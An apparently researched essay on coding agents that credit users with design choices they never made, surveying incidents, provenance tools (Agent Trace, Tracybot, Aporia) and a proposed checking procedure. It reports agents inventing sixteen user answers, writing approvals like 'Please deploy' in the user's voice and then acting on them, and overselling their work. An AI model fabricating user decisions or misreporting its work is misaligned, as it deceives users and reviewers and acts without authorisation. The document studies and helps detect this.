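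The agent never mentioned the problem. After every empty result, it named in its reasoning a specific option that the user had supposedly selected, such as "Auto-merge when possible", "Keep both versions" or "Existing footer", and repeated it back as the user's decision. It then wrote and committed the decisions file and presented a summary headed "Decisions Captured", which listed a dozen product decisions.

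In the next message, the user asked "why i was not asked any questions" and where the answers had come from. The agent admitted, "I was effectively making up all the decisions myself", and said the file recorded "decisions you never made". The commit had only reached a feature branch, and it was reverted after the user objected.

The tool and the model both contributed to this. The tool reported that the user had answered when they had not, but its empty result gave the model no basis for "Existing footer". An agent that trusted the tool could have concluded at most that the user had replied and the reply had been lost.

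A reviewer could easily have missed the invented answers, because the report agreed with the file and the transcript contained sixteen questions, each followed by a line stating that the user had answered. The user noticed because no questions had appeared. If only two of the sixteen calls had failed, the two invented answers would have been much harder to spot among fourteen real ones, because the user would have remembered answering questions.

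### Software that records the wrong answer

In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the software itself has marked questions as skipped by users who had not skipped them, according to a thread on Cursor's forum, *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. Cursor's reply explains that a dropped connection can leave a question without an answer, and the software then turns the empty result into the message "Questions skipped by the user". The message appeared after anywhere from 44 seconds to three hours, sometimes while the user was typing a reply.

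An agent that receives this message and reports "you skipped my questions, so I chose pandas" describes its transcript correctly, but the user never decided to skip them. Anyone who checks the report against the transcript will reach the same wrong conclusion. The user who started the thread proposed separate messages for a timeout and a deliberate skip. Cursor added the proposal to its ticket but gave no date for a fix.

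Claude Code briefly had a feature that could cause similar confusion. If the user did not reply to a question within 60 seconds, it picked an option itself. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes a developer finding in July 2026 that this had happened three times while they were still thinking. Anthropic later made the feature opt-in. The developer does not describe the agent attributing these picks to the user, so this isn't a case of false credit. But a question followed by a selected option looks just like a choice the user accepted to anyone who doesn't know about the timer.

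Anthropic changed cloud sessions in Cowork, its agent for general office work, so that a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point) can no longer replace the user's answer to a question before Claude reads it. The changelog entry mentions no incident, but it implies that a hook could previously replace the answer without Claude being able to detect the change.

### Instructions the agent wrote to itself

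Agents have also invented entire user messages, not just the content of a reply as in the empty-answers case. Gareth Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two examples from January 2026. In one, Dwyer, a programmer, was running Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. He asked it to preview an article he was writing and list the five worst typos or errors. It listed five, then wrote: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It followed this instruction and published the draft with the errors.

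When Dwyer asked what had happened, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the errors and deployed the article again.

The second example did less harm. Claude Code had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that he would check the Paris route by hand.

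Both invented messages give approval for an action or for ending one, but the first also comes close to falsely attributing a design choice to the user. By calling the typos intentional, the agent presented accidents as Dwyer's decisions. A coding agent would make the same mistake if it wrongly said that the user wanted an odd function name or a missing check.

In a second post, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer collected similar cases from other people. One Reddit user's screenshot shows Claude writing "Tear down the H100 too", meaning a server with an expensive AI chip, and then attributing the instruction to the user. The best-documented case comes from Daniel Janus, who published the full transcript and described the project in *Translating non-trivial codebases with Claude*. He was having Claude Code rewrite a Haskell program in Clojure when it asked "Shall I commit this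 progress?" and then replied yes in his name. Several background commands had finished after the question, and he thinks Claude Code mistook their notifications for his reply.

### Is the software or the model at fault?

Dwyer blamed the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and stores its output. He suspected that it was labelling some of Claude's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why the agent so confidently attributed them to Dwyer. If so, the model correctly read a mislabelled record.

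Faults in the harness have looked like faults in the model before. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that Anthropic traced two months of complaints about Claude Code to three problems in the harness and none in the models. One problem was a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful. But Anthropic introduced that bug on 26 March, so it cannot explain what Dwyer saw in January, and the complaints were about quality in general, not about who had said what.

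Several readers disagreed with Dwyer because people had reported similar mix-ups with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and he added their objection to his post. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also gives some support to the view that the model is at fault. It found that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label. "Please deploy" sounds like a user, so a model might attribute it to the user even if the label is correct.

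That would explain why the agent later credited Dwyer with the message, but not why it wrote a message in his voice. The two errors may have different causes. Telling them apart would require the exact text of the model's input and output, including the labels that separate speakers.

| What the log shows | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the message in its own turn, and the harness labelled it as the model's | The model, which misread a correct record |
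| The model wrote the message in its own turn, and the harness labelled it as the user's | The harness, for the later claim that the user sent it |
| The model produced a marker that opens the user's turn, and the harness let it carry on | Both |
| The message came from another program, and the harness labelled it as the user's | The harness |

Researchers could test this further by restoring the session to the point just before Dwyer's question, correcting the label if it was wrong, and asking the question several times. If the agent still insisted that the message was Dwyer's, a wrong label could not be the whole explanation. Running the same model in a different harness would also help. The dispute remains open because most of the public evidence consists of screenshots, which don't show the labels.

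### Anthropic's change to notifications

Anthropic has since changed how Claude Code handles one such situation. In the notes for version 2.1.205, Anthropic writes that notifications from background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, which is meant to prevent agents from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.205* (2026) dates the release to 8 July 2026, about five months after Dwyer's first post.

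The note is good evidence that Anthropic considered invented approvals a real problem, though it gives no figures for how often they occurred or how well the change works. It does not settle the dispute. Although the change is to the harness, it only gives the model a clearer sentence to read, which a model that always kept track of who was speaking would not need.

The change fits Janus's case because the invented approval came just after background commands had finished. It would not have helped the user whose sixteen answers came back empty, because the question tool returned a message that the user had answered. Dwyer mentions no background task in either of his own examples, although he suspected that Claude Code's heavier use of sub-agents was related to them.

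### Summaries that could turn choices into requirements

Compaction could lead an agent to credit the user with a decision the user never made, even if no message is invented. Suppose the agent working on the orders page decides that an export with no orders should contain only the column headings, and the session later outgrows the context window and is summarised. If the summary lists this behaviour under "requirements", nothing left in the agent's context shows that the user never asked for it. The agent could then follow its notes and report the behaviour as requested.

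Agents could plausibly come to credit users with design choices this way, but no well-sourced case shows it happening in a real session. The false approvals in Chu's summaries concerned permissions, and the agent in Woolford and Suzuki's session credited itself, rather than the user, with a claim from its summary.

Dwyer's readers noticed that speaker mix-ups tend to occur as a conversation approaches the limit of the context window. Tools also compact sessions into summaries at that point, but the readers did not link the mix-ups to the summaries. Long conversations may cause mix-ups on their own, and they also contain more messages to confuse. A convincing case that summaries are a cause would need the full transcript, the summary made from it and a later report that credits the user with a choice found only in the summary.

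The decisions file in Transluce's example could have had the same effect. An agent that started from the file would have found a dozen decisions attributed to the user, with no indication that they were based on empty results. The user objected before the workflow reached that point.

### How often this happens

These cases show that agents sometimes credit users with decisions the users never made, and they illustrate several ways this happens, but they can't establish how common it is. Transluce's study gives a rate only for a much broader category called overselling, in which an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports.

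| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The 1.8% corresponds to about 86 sessions. Transluce's conclusion describes them as cases where an agent invented human approval or reported that a review had passed before it finished. But the rubric also covers made-up test results, false reports of deleted data and much else. There is no separate count of invented user decisions, so their rate could be far below 1.8%.

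However, the rubric would probably miss many milder cases of false credit. Claude Opus 5 applied it to each transcript, looking for statements about what the agent had done, what worked and what it had verified. In one of the rubric's examples of acceptable behaviour, an agent guesses, without evidence, why an earlier change had removed some code. The rubric classes the guess as harmless because it wouldn't lead a reasonable user to act differently. A judge could excuse "As requested, an export with no orders returns the column headings only" on the same grounds.

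The severe category is narrower still, because it excludes false claims that the agent had some basis for and seems to have believed. If an agent treated the user's yes to streaming as approval of `csv_utils.py`, for example, its claim would probably not qualify. Transluce also designed its procedure to avoid false alarms, and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every severe verdict.

The large gap between the two sets of sessions is another reason not to generalise from either. Opus 4.6, now an old model, also accounts for 3,741 of the 4,788 SWE-chat sessions.

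Dwyer's cases don show how often the problem occurs, because there is no count of the sessions they came from. He saw it a few times in one day and then not for months, and he suspects that people only notice it when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad. People post on Reddit about an agent that invents an order to tear down a server, but they probably wouldn't post about one that invents a request for a separate file.

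## Transcripts and decision records: what the tools can show

A reviewer who wants to know whether the user asked for pandas needs the transcript, which Claude Code stores by default on the machine where the session ran. Colleagues who open the pull request see only the code and the agent's description of it. Several tools now save the conversation alongside the code, link lines of code to it, or keep a separate list of decisions.

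### Saving sessions with the code

Entire is a command-line tool that captures sessions from Claude Code, Codex and several other agents. According to Entire's *Checkpoints*, the tool attaches session data to each user or agent commit and adds a line with a checkpoint ID to the commit message. In Entire's own account of the design, Scarlett (2026) writes that the permanent record can include transcripts, prompts and file changes. SpecStory, a similar tool, saves conversations as text files in the project folder.

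If the orders session is saved this way, a colleague can easily find the request for pandas. It is harder to confirm that `csv_utils.py` was the agent's idea, because the user may have asked for the file in an earlier session that nobody captured. A saved session contains much of the evidence for an attribution report, but somebody still has to sort the choices into those the user specified and those the agent made.

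*How Entire Works Under the Hood* points out that squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one, also break the link from code to session. Anyone with access to the repository can read the transcripts, which may discourage some teams from saving them. Entire has changed its storage since launch, so these limits may no longer fully apply.

### From a line of code to a conversation

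Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification for recording which code an AI wrote. Each trace record lists files, each file lists the conversations that contributed to it, and each conversation lists the ranges of lines it produced. Suppose the agent creates `csv_utils.py` with 24 lines, the first of which imports pandas. The record would contain roughly this:

| Level | Field | Value |
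|---|---|---|
| Record | Revision | The ID of the commit |
| File | Path | `csv_utils.py` |
| Conversation | URL | A link to the orders session |
| Conversation | Contributor | `ai`, with the name of the model |
| Range | Start and end line | 1 and 24 |

To look up the import, a tool uses Git's blame command to find the commit that last changed line 1. It then opens the trace for that commit and file and finds the range that includes the line.

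These fields show that an AI wrote the line, and in which conversation, but not whether the user asked for pandas. They could all be the same if the agent had picked pandas without the user mentioning it. The import also gets the same label as the function `rows_to_csv` further down, although the user specified the import and the agent chose the function. The four contributor types (human, AI, mixed and unknown) describe who wrote the code. "Mixed" means that a person edited the AI's code or the AI edited a person's, not that they made a decision together.

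The link to the conversation could settle the question, but it is optional. A minimal record identifies only the file, the lines and the type of contributor. Vendors may add their own metadata, which could record that the user specified pandas, but other tools would not be able to interpret it. Some choices also do not correspond to a single range of lines. The choice to stream may involve several functions in two files, and if the agent decides not to check who may download the orders, there is no line to label.

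In November 2026 the specification was still version 0.1.0 and a request for comments, as it had been in January. Its example records violate its own schema, which allows version numbers such as "1.0" but not "0.1.0". Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an April entry in the consultancy's guide to new technology, reports early support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode and an implementation in Git AI, a tool that tracks AI-written code. Thoughtworks placed the specification in its "Assess" category and advised teams that use coding agents to look at tools that support it.

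Tools that take the reader from a line to a conversation differ in how much of the conversation they show. Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Tracybot*, compared their own tool with three others as of October 2026. Applied to the orders session, their descriptions imply the following:

| Tool | What the reader sees for a line | For the pandas import |
|---|---|---|
| Git AI and Cursor Blame | A summary of the session or its prompts | The request, if the summary includes it |
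| PromptTrace | The one prompt that produced the line | "Yes, do that." |
| Tracybot | The planning prompts, the final prompt and the agent's replies | Both user messages, including "Use pandas" |

Tracybot groups these messages because the last prompt before an edit is often a short approval that makes no sense without the plan. With Claude Code and Codex, it includes up to five earlier prompts from the same session that changed no files. The group could therefore omit an instruction from much earlier in the session or from a standing instruction file.

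Tracybot can also export a group of messages as a decision record, listing the options the agent offered and the one the developer chose. It labels the record "accepted" once somebody commits the code. But a developer can commit code without approving every choice in it, and the agent may make the commit itself. Tracybot could therefore label a record that covers `csv_utils.py` "accepted" even though the user never discussed the file.

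In a survey of 24 people, 21 rated Tracybot's grouping at least four out of six for how clearly it represents the developer's intent. They judged it from screenshots, and 19 had no more than two years of professional experience, so the survey doesn't show whether the tool helps reviewers tell who made a choice.

### Signed transcripts

A transcript is weak evidence if somebody could have edited it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for sessions from different agents, with a digital signature that reveals later changes. Version 01, dated 31 August 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that sets internet standards. The format separates user messages from agent messages, tool calls and tool results, so a reader could check whether "Use pandas" came from the user. For code authorship, it uses the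 same four contributor types as Agent Trace. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) noted in a February working copy, *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, that they had not yet validated against real data the part that links sessions to lines of code.

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose signed records that tie agent sessions to the commit they produced. They stress that a valid signature does not show that the record contains every relevant fact or that its claims are accurate. In the session where sixteen questions went unanswered, a signature would have covered sixteen tool results that wrongly stated the user had answered. The same applies to Cursor's false messages about skipped questions.

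### Lists of decisions

Other tools record the decisions themselves. Aporia, the programming assistant in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about how a feature should behave and stores the answers in a list called the Decision Bank. Programmers can also add their own decisions. For each decision, Aporia writes a set of tests and displays the original question next to them.

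On the orders page, Aporia might ask whether an export with no orders should contain the column headings. If the user answered yes, this would be an accepted choice, and the entry in the bank would be good evidence of that approval. A decision the programmer adds without being asked is a specified choice. But the bank only includes choices that somebody raised and that concern behaviour a test can check, so the name `rows_to_csv` and the separate file would not qualify.

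In the study, 14 programmers each added one feature to a conference management system with Aporia and another with Claude Code, with 25 minutes for each feature. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, without looking at the code, the programmers described the rules they thought it followed, such as who could see a paper's reviewers. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described conflicted with the code when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. They also made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to a question with Aporia as with Claude Code, and about three times as many decisions overall, though counting decisions in an ordinary chat involves some judgement.

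These results show that the programmers understood their code better, but not whether they knew who chose what. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and the bank records such answers the same way as considered ones.

*Decision log* (2026), a page from the code-hosting company GitLab, describes the design of a list of decisions that both people and agents can write to. Each entry has a description, an author, a date and a status of pending or decided. Agents read the log when they start a task. The page dates from April and gives the design's maturity as "Still defining".

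The author field doesn't distinguish who wrote an entry from who made the decision. If the user asks for pandas in a chat and the agent adds this to the log, the agent is presumably the author, as it would be for an entry about `csv_utils.py`. The log would need a second field for who made the decision, preferably with a link to the message in which they made it.

*Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) describes Sdlicit, a tool that starts earlier, with a client's brief. It turns the brief into a statement of work, then into architecture decisions, requirements, user stories and test scenarios. Requirements have identifiers, which later documents use to link back to them. In tests on a time-tracking application, Sdlicit produced an average of 87 of these links per run, compared with 16 when a model generated everything from a single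 prompt. All of Sdlicit's links pointed to requirements that existed.

That check doesn't establish that the client wanted the requirement. Sdlicit's runs averaged about 47 distinct requirement identifiers and the single-prompt runs about 8, all from the same brief. Some of the extra requirements may spell out what the client meant, but others may be the model's own ideas. Once such an idea has an identifier, every later document can cite it correctly, and a coding agent that receives the requirements could truthfully report that it followed them. To attribute the choice to the client, a reader would have to trace it to a sentence in the brief.

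Sdlicit is meant to have an engineer defend and confirm the decisions. For their automated tests, Krijgsman and colleagues switched off the part that questions the engineer, because nobody was there to answer, and they have not yet run a user study.

### Requests that no longer apply

A list of decisions also has to reflect changes of mind. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can work out which requirements still apply. For each of five programming tasks, they wrote several conversation histories that ended with the same requirements. One history stated the requirements once. Others repeated them, introduced them in stages, replaced an earlier request or cancelled a temporary one. The agents saw the whole history before writing any code.

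Agents succeeded about equally often with the direct request (78.8%) and the other histories (78.7%). But in 35 of the 100 complete sets of runs where the agent succeeded with the direct request, it failed with at least one of the other histories. In one case, the agent kept an old rule about missing passwords and keys after the user had replaced it.

Some of the 35 may be ordinary variation between runs. Each set included four further attempts, and an agent that fails one attempt in ten at random would fail at least one of four about 34% of the time. The researchers report no comparable figure for repeating the direct request. Restating the requirements caused more failures (19) than replacing (8) or cancelling (13) a request, so the results don't show that changes of mind are the main problem.

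The researchers suggest that agents keep a ledger in which each requirement has an identifier, a scope and a status, such as active, superseded or cancelled. They call this a hypothesis and have not tested it. The ledger would help reviewers catch reports that attribute a choice to an instruction the user has since replaced. Suppose the user first asks for Python's `csv` module and later writes, "Use pandas instead." If the agent uses `csv` and reports that the user asked for it, a reviewer who searches the transcript will find the first request, which seems to confirm the report. A ledger would show that the request no longer applied. It would not list the agent's own choices, but a reviewer could look for them among the choices that match no active requirement and no existing code.

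### Recording choices during the work or afterwards

An agent can record each choice as it makes it or describe its choices at the end. The earlier record has an advantage because compaction is less likely to have removed the user's instruction by then, and the agent can't yet adjust its explanation to fit how the work turned out.

An agent's tools can require it to record its reasons before it acts. A shell tool, for example, can refuse to run a command unless the agent gives a written reason and chooses a purpose from a fixed list, with options such as "gathering information" or "checking finished work". File-editing tools can require a reason too. The software can then catch some contradictions, such as a command labeled "gathering information" that deletes a file.

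A tool that records the agent's reason for a choice cannot verify the reason or identify who made the choice. An agent could create `csv_utils.py` with the reason "Keep the CSV formatting separate from the route." The reader would learn why the agent thought the file was useful, but not whether the user had asked for it. A required field could make the agent record where each choice came from, but the entry would still be the agent's own account.

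Recording decisions early also doesn't prevent an agent from making up the user's choices. In Transluce's example, the agent named an option as the user's choice immediately after each empty result, so an earlier record would have contained the same error. A rule that each entry must quote the user's answer might have prevented it, because there was no answer to quote.

A model writing a record later can also produce a plausible account of a discussion it had no access to. Krijgsman and colleagues gave Sdlicit the original problem descriptions for ten decisions from Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft software project. A judge model rated four of Sdlicit's decisions as matching the real ones and the other six as different but justifiable. In eight cases the options Sdlicit listed diverged from those the project had recorded, and in the other two they overlapped only partly. The test measured design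 ability, not memory, but a reader who saw only Sdlicit's records could easily take its options for the ones the team had discussed. Tracybot reduces this risk by taking the options from the conversation and leaving the developer to write the reasons.

Recording decisions early usually takes more time or text than summarizing them at the end, which takes a single message. Requiring a reason adds text to every command. Sdlicit took an average of 32 minutes per run, compared with about one minute for the single prompt, though it also produced far more material. Aporia's users did not report significantly more mental effort than with Claude Code, but many said they would prefer an ordinary agent for small edits or when they had clear goals.

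No published study appears to compare how accurately the two approaches attribute choices. Albu and colleagues propose a related experiment in which developers would review changes with either full conversations or summaries.

### Whether people read the records

Developers who look at these records tend to do so selectively. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, including eight software engineers, for *From Watching to Steering*. Like the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, most reviewed the work afterwards, although some watched ambiguous or risky tasks more closely. The interviewees doubted the summaries agents gave of their own work and preferred records of observable actions.

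A better display makes traces much easier to use. Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which shows a session as a diagram of connected steps. They tested it by having 20 people answer questions about ten recorded sessions. Each person used the diagram for half the questions and OpenCode's ordinary log for the other half. Participants answered 95% correctly with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took an average of 44 seconds with the diagram and 100 with the log. The questions were about what the agent had done and why it had failed, not who had made a choice. Participants had to read the traces to answer, so the test doesn't show how often they would open one at work.

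When eight other users tried VibeTrace on full tasks, six spent most of their time in the panel with the diagram, though the researchers had asked them to interpret the agent's actions. They generally found the relevant part through the conversation and then looked up details, rather than reading everything. One user building a meal-suggestion app noticed in the finished app that the agent had picked a visual style he didn't want without asking him. He used the trace to return to the step before the agent started building and told it to settle the design with him first. A function name or an extra file would have been much harder to notice in the finished app.

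VibeTrace then turned his correction into a reusable instruction to confirm the visual style before building. Its update format keeps a reference to the session and feedback behind each new instruction. Without that reference, a later reader might assume the user had written the instruction.

Length also affects whether people use a record. Eleven of the 14 participants in the Aporia study said they did not always engage with the tests that either tool wrote, and one found them too verbose to check. On average, participants rated Aporia's tests 3.3 out of 5 for usefulness and the Decision Bank 4.4. Several returned to the bank to see what they had decided, and one called it "a quick mental map". The researchers attribute the difference to how easily people could skim the bank.

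## How to check an attribution report

No published study appears to describe how to check whether an agent attributed its design choices correctly. The following procedure is an untested proposal that combines methods from studies of related problems. It requires the transcript, any standing instruction files, the repository as it was before the session, the finished code and the agent's report.

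1. List the design choices in the finished code without reading the report.
2. Label each choice as specified, accepted, inherited or the agent's own, and quote a source for the label.
3. Match the report to the list, noting how the agent attributed each choice or that it left the choice out.
4. Count the results separately for each origin.

### Listing and labelling the choices

It is safer to compare the finished code with the original repository before reading the report, because a reviewer who reads the report first will tend to overlook choices it doesn't mention. The reviewer can list each point that a maintainer could change independently. On the orders page, pandas is one entry and the separate file `csv_utils.py` is another. Some choices leave nothing in the code, such as a decision not to check who may download the orders, so the reviewer also has to consider what another programmer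 might have added. Models can help, but they miss some choices and invent others, so the reviewer should merge lists from at least two people or models. It also helps to mark the choices that would be hard to reverse, because omitting a new database from the report matters more than omitting a function name.

Each label needs evidence that somebody else can check. For a specified choice, this is a quotation from a user message or an instruction file. An accepted choice needs two quotations, the agent's proposal and the user's approval. An inherited choice needs a file in the original repository that already contains it. The agent's own choices have no source to quote, so the reviewer records where they searched for one.

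*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses similar rules for a different purpose, which is to turn recorded coding sessions into simulated users who can respond to a new agent attempting the same task. A model drafts a list of what the user wanted, a second pass checks the list against the session, and a third corrects it. The list may require a particular approach only if the user explicitly requested it, or explicitly accepted it when the agent took it. Without this rule, the simulated user might object when a new agent picked a different but equally good function name. Any names in the list must also come from the user or the starting environment, not from the recorded agent.

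The checking model in this system has to treat the drafting model's stated reasons as "claims, not evidence". A reviewer should likewise treat a coding agent's "as you requested" as a claim that only the user's own words can confirm, even if the phrase appears long before the final report.

Drafting and correcting each list cost about $3 on average, so a team could afford to do this for a sample of its sessions. However, Kim and colleagues evaluate how well the simulated users behave, which doesn't give an error rate for the labels. They also note that developers may edit files outside the conversation. Anyone who read only the messages would mistake such an edit for the agent's own choice. The reviewer can catch most of these cases by comparing the finished code with the edits in the agent's tool calls and excluding whatever the agent did not write.

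### Labels that are hard to settle

Some requirements are missing from the request but fairly obvious from the project. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, had people annotate 100 sessions from SWE-chat. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52.49% of the useful requirements in later messages before users stated them, for example from the existing code or from errors that had already appeared. The annotators knew what the user went on to ask for, which probably made some requirements look more obvious than they had been.

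In one example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge the customer twice. Suppose the agent reads the logs and adds a check that prevents this. The check is the agent's own choice, because nobody asked for it and no existing code settled it. A good report would present it as the agent's addition and mention the logs. If the user later writes "make sure nobody pays twice", the requirement is specified from that message onwards, but the reviewer should label the choice by what the user had said when the agent made it.

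An attribution score should measure whether the agent disclosed the design choices it made, not how many it made. When Liu and colleagues gave eight frontier models only part of a task's requirements, success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points compared with the full specification. An agent that inferred more of the missing requirements would make more choices of its own and do better work.

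Silence after a proposal is another difficult case. Suppose the agent writes that it will put the formatting code in a separate file, and the user's next message is about something else. Under the definition of an accepted choice, the separate file is still the agent's own choice. Kim and colleagues, however, assume that users accepted any outcome they did not object to, because a simulated user needs some view of the finished work. They acknowledge that a real user may have been unhappy and said nothing. A user may also not have read the proposal.

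The meaning of a short reply depends on the message it answers. Under one *SWE-WhatIf* rule, a turn that only keeps the exchange going "expresses nothing", which is sensible for "continue". Liu's annotators also filtered out bare replies such as "yes", because they were looking for new requirements. A reviewer of attribution can't discard them, since "Yes, do that" is the only evidence that the user accepted streaming on the orders page. If a user answers a five-point plan with "looks good", the reasonable reading is that they accepted those five points as written, but not the details the agent added while carrying them out.

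Separating the goal from the means helps when a request is vague. If the user asks for a file that opens properly in Excel, the user specified that result, but the agent chose the marker it adds to display accented letters. The reviewer would list these as two entries. Some labels will still be uncertain, so two people should label a sample independently. The reviewer should then calculate the scores with the disputed labels resolved each way to see whether the conclusion changes.

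### An example with 40 choices

Matching sentences in the report to entries in the list also needs rules, because one sentence can cover several entries. A sentence like "the export uses pandas" mentions a choice without attributing it to anyone, so it needs its own category. A model could do the matching, but people should first check a sample by hand, since a similar model-based check by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich failed.

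Suppose a session contains 40 design choices. The user specified 12, the existing code settled 6, and the other 22 were the agent's own. The user approved no proposals, and the report attributes every choice it mentions. These invented results show how the scoring works:

| Origin | Reported as specified | Reported as the agent's own | Left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
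| Inherited | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent's own | 2 | 9 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 14 | 40 |

The report mentions 22 choices that were either specified or the agent's own, and it attributes 19 of them correctly (86%). This percentage excludes choices the agent left out. The agent made 22 choices of its own but disclosed only 9 of them (41%), so a reader looking for decisions to review would miss more than half. The "specified" labels are correct in 10 of 13 cases (77%). A colleague who trusted them would treat three choices as the user's requirements when the user had never asked for them.

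The separate counts show more about what went wrong than a single combined score would. If omissions count as errors, the agent was right about 19 of the 40 choices (48%). A report that attributed all 40 choices to the agent would be right about 22 (55%), but it would identify none of the user's 12 requirements. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) deals with a similar problem by comparing each model with a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, and scoring only the improvement. The agent would score below zero by that measure.

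A single session gives only a rough estimate of how many of its own choices an agent discloses. If it discloses 9 of 22, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 61%, even if the choices are independent. They often aren't, because an agent that forgets to mention a new file will probably forget the functions in it too. A team comparing two agents therefore needs many sessions, even if each session contains many choices.

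A reviewer with little time could check only the 13 choices the agent reported as specified, searching the transcript for the user message that specified each one. This would find the three choices wrongly credited to the user but none of the 14 omissions. An automatic checker such as FaithDetector would also miss the omissions, because it too starts from the claims in the report.

### Why not ask the user

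It might seem quicker to ask the user which choices were theirs. For Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, 184 people thought of ideas for solving everyday and social problems and wrote a sentence about each. They did half of the ideas and half of the sentences with a chatbot, copying its text directly, and the rest alone. About six days later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked where each idea and each sentence had come from. Participants identified the source of the idea correctly in 65.8% of cases. The estimates for the four combinations differ widely:

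| Idea | Sentence | Source of the idea identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% |
| Alone | With the chatbot | 64.0% |
| With the chatbot | Alone | 37.7% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the last figure means that people who had written the sentence themselves usually remembered the chatbot's idea as their own. Their confidence was only slightly lower, averaging 80.0 out of 100 compared with 85.2 when no chatbot was involved. In both mixed groups, people were about as confident in their wrong answers about the idea as in their right ones.

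A coding agent normally writes the code, so the second and third rows are the closest comparison. A developer who made mistakes at the same rates would label about four of the 12 specified choices in the example as the agent's, and four or five of the agent's 22 choices as the user's. With about nine errors, the developer's labels would be no use for checking a report that mislabelled three of the same choices.

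Zindulka and colleagues tested ideas and sentences, not code, and a developer asked an hour after the session might do much better. Developers also know things that aren't in the transcript, such as an instruction a manager gave in a meeting. The reviewer can reasonably ask the developer where to look, but should still find a written source before changing a label.

### Deleting "Use pandas"

A version of the removal test can show whether the agent would have used pandas anyway. The result doesn't change the label, because the user did ask for pandas. To run the test, a checker can restore the original repository, send the request without "Use pandas", and record which library the agent picks. The checker would do this perhaps ten times, and ten more times with the sentence included, because the original session is only one sample of the agent's behavior.

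Suppose the agent uses pandas in all ten runs with the sentence and in six of the ten without it. The agent usually chooses pandas anyway, but the sentence seems to make that choice more reliable. Zeng and colleagues also sample several answers to an original and an edited prompt, but for yes-or-no questions they compare only the most common answer to each. That method would record no change here, because pandas is the most common choice both times, so it is better to report both counts.

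Asking the agent to predict the result takes less compute but is not very reliable. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a function that finds the largest item in a list, and it used an explicit loop in two of five samples. When the researchers added an instruction to introduce three helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`, it used a loop in all five. The model had predicted that the instruction would make no difference, reasoning that it could create the variables without using them.

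Reruns are harder when a choice depends on several messages. If the agent does not propose streaming in a rerun, the user's recorded "Yes, do that" makes no sense. To test the choice of pandas, the experimenter can stop each run once the agent has picked a library. For later choices, a simulated user could write suitable replies, but this adds its own errors. Kim and colleagues had a judge model compare their simulator's replies with what the real users wrote, and the average similarity was 53.2 out of 100.

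### The agent against an outside reader

An agent's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The most important baseline is the score of a report by a second model that has only the transcript and the files an outside reviewer would use. The reviewer scores both reports against the same list. If the second model does as well, a team could have it write all the attribution reports, and the agent's report would deserve no extra trust just because the agent did the work.

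Researchers use similar comparisons to define introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes two standards. Under the first, a model has to predict its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model can. The second, which *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes, is stricter. The model's method has to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. For example, a model might work out its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, by generating text and examining it. This doesn't count as introspection, because an outsider could prompt the model and do the same.

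An agent doesn't have to meet either standard to write a useful attribution report. It also needs less computation than a second model would, because it already has the session in its context and the second model would have to read it from the beginning.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that any advantage from being the same model is small. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then used the explanations to predict how the first model would answer a similar case. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each explanation delivered:

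gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

They also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanation and 31.7% with another model's. Hidden reasoning available only to the original model may explain part of the difference, but the Gemma 3 models, which do no such reasoning, also gained slightly more from their own explanations.

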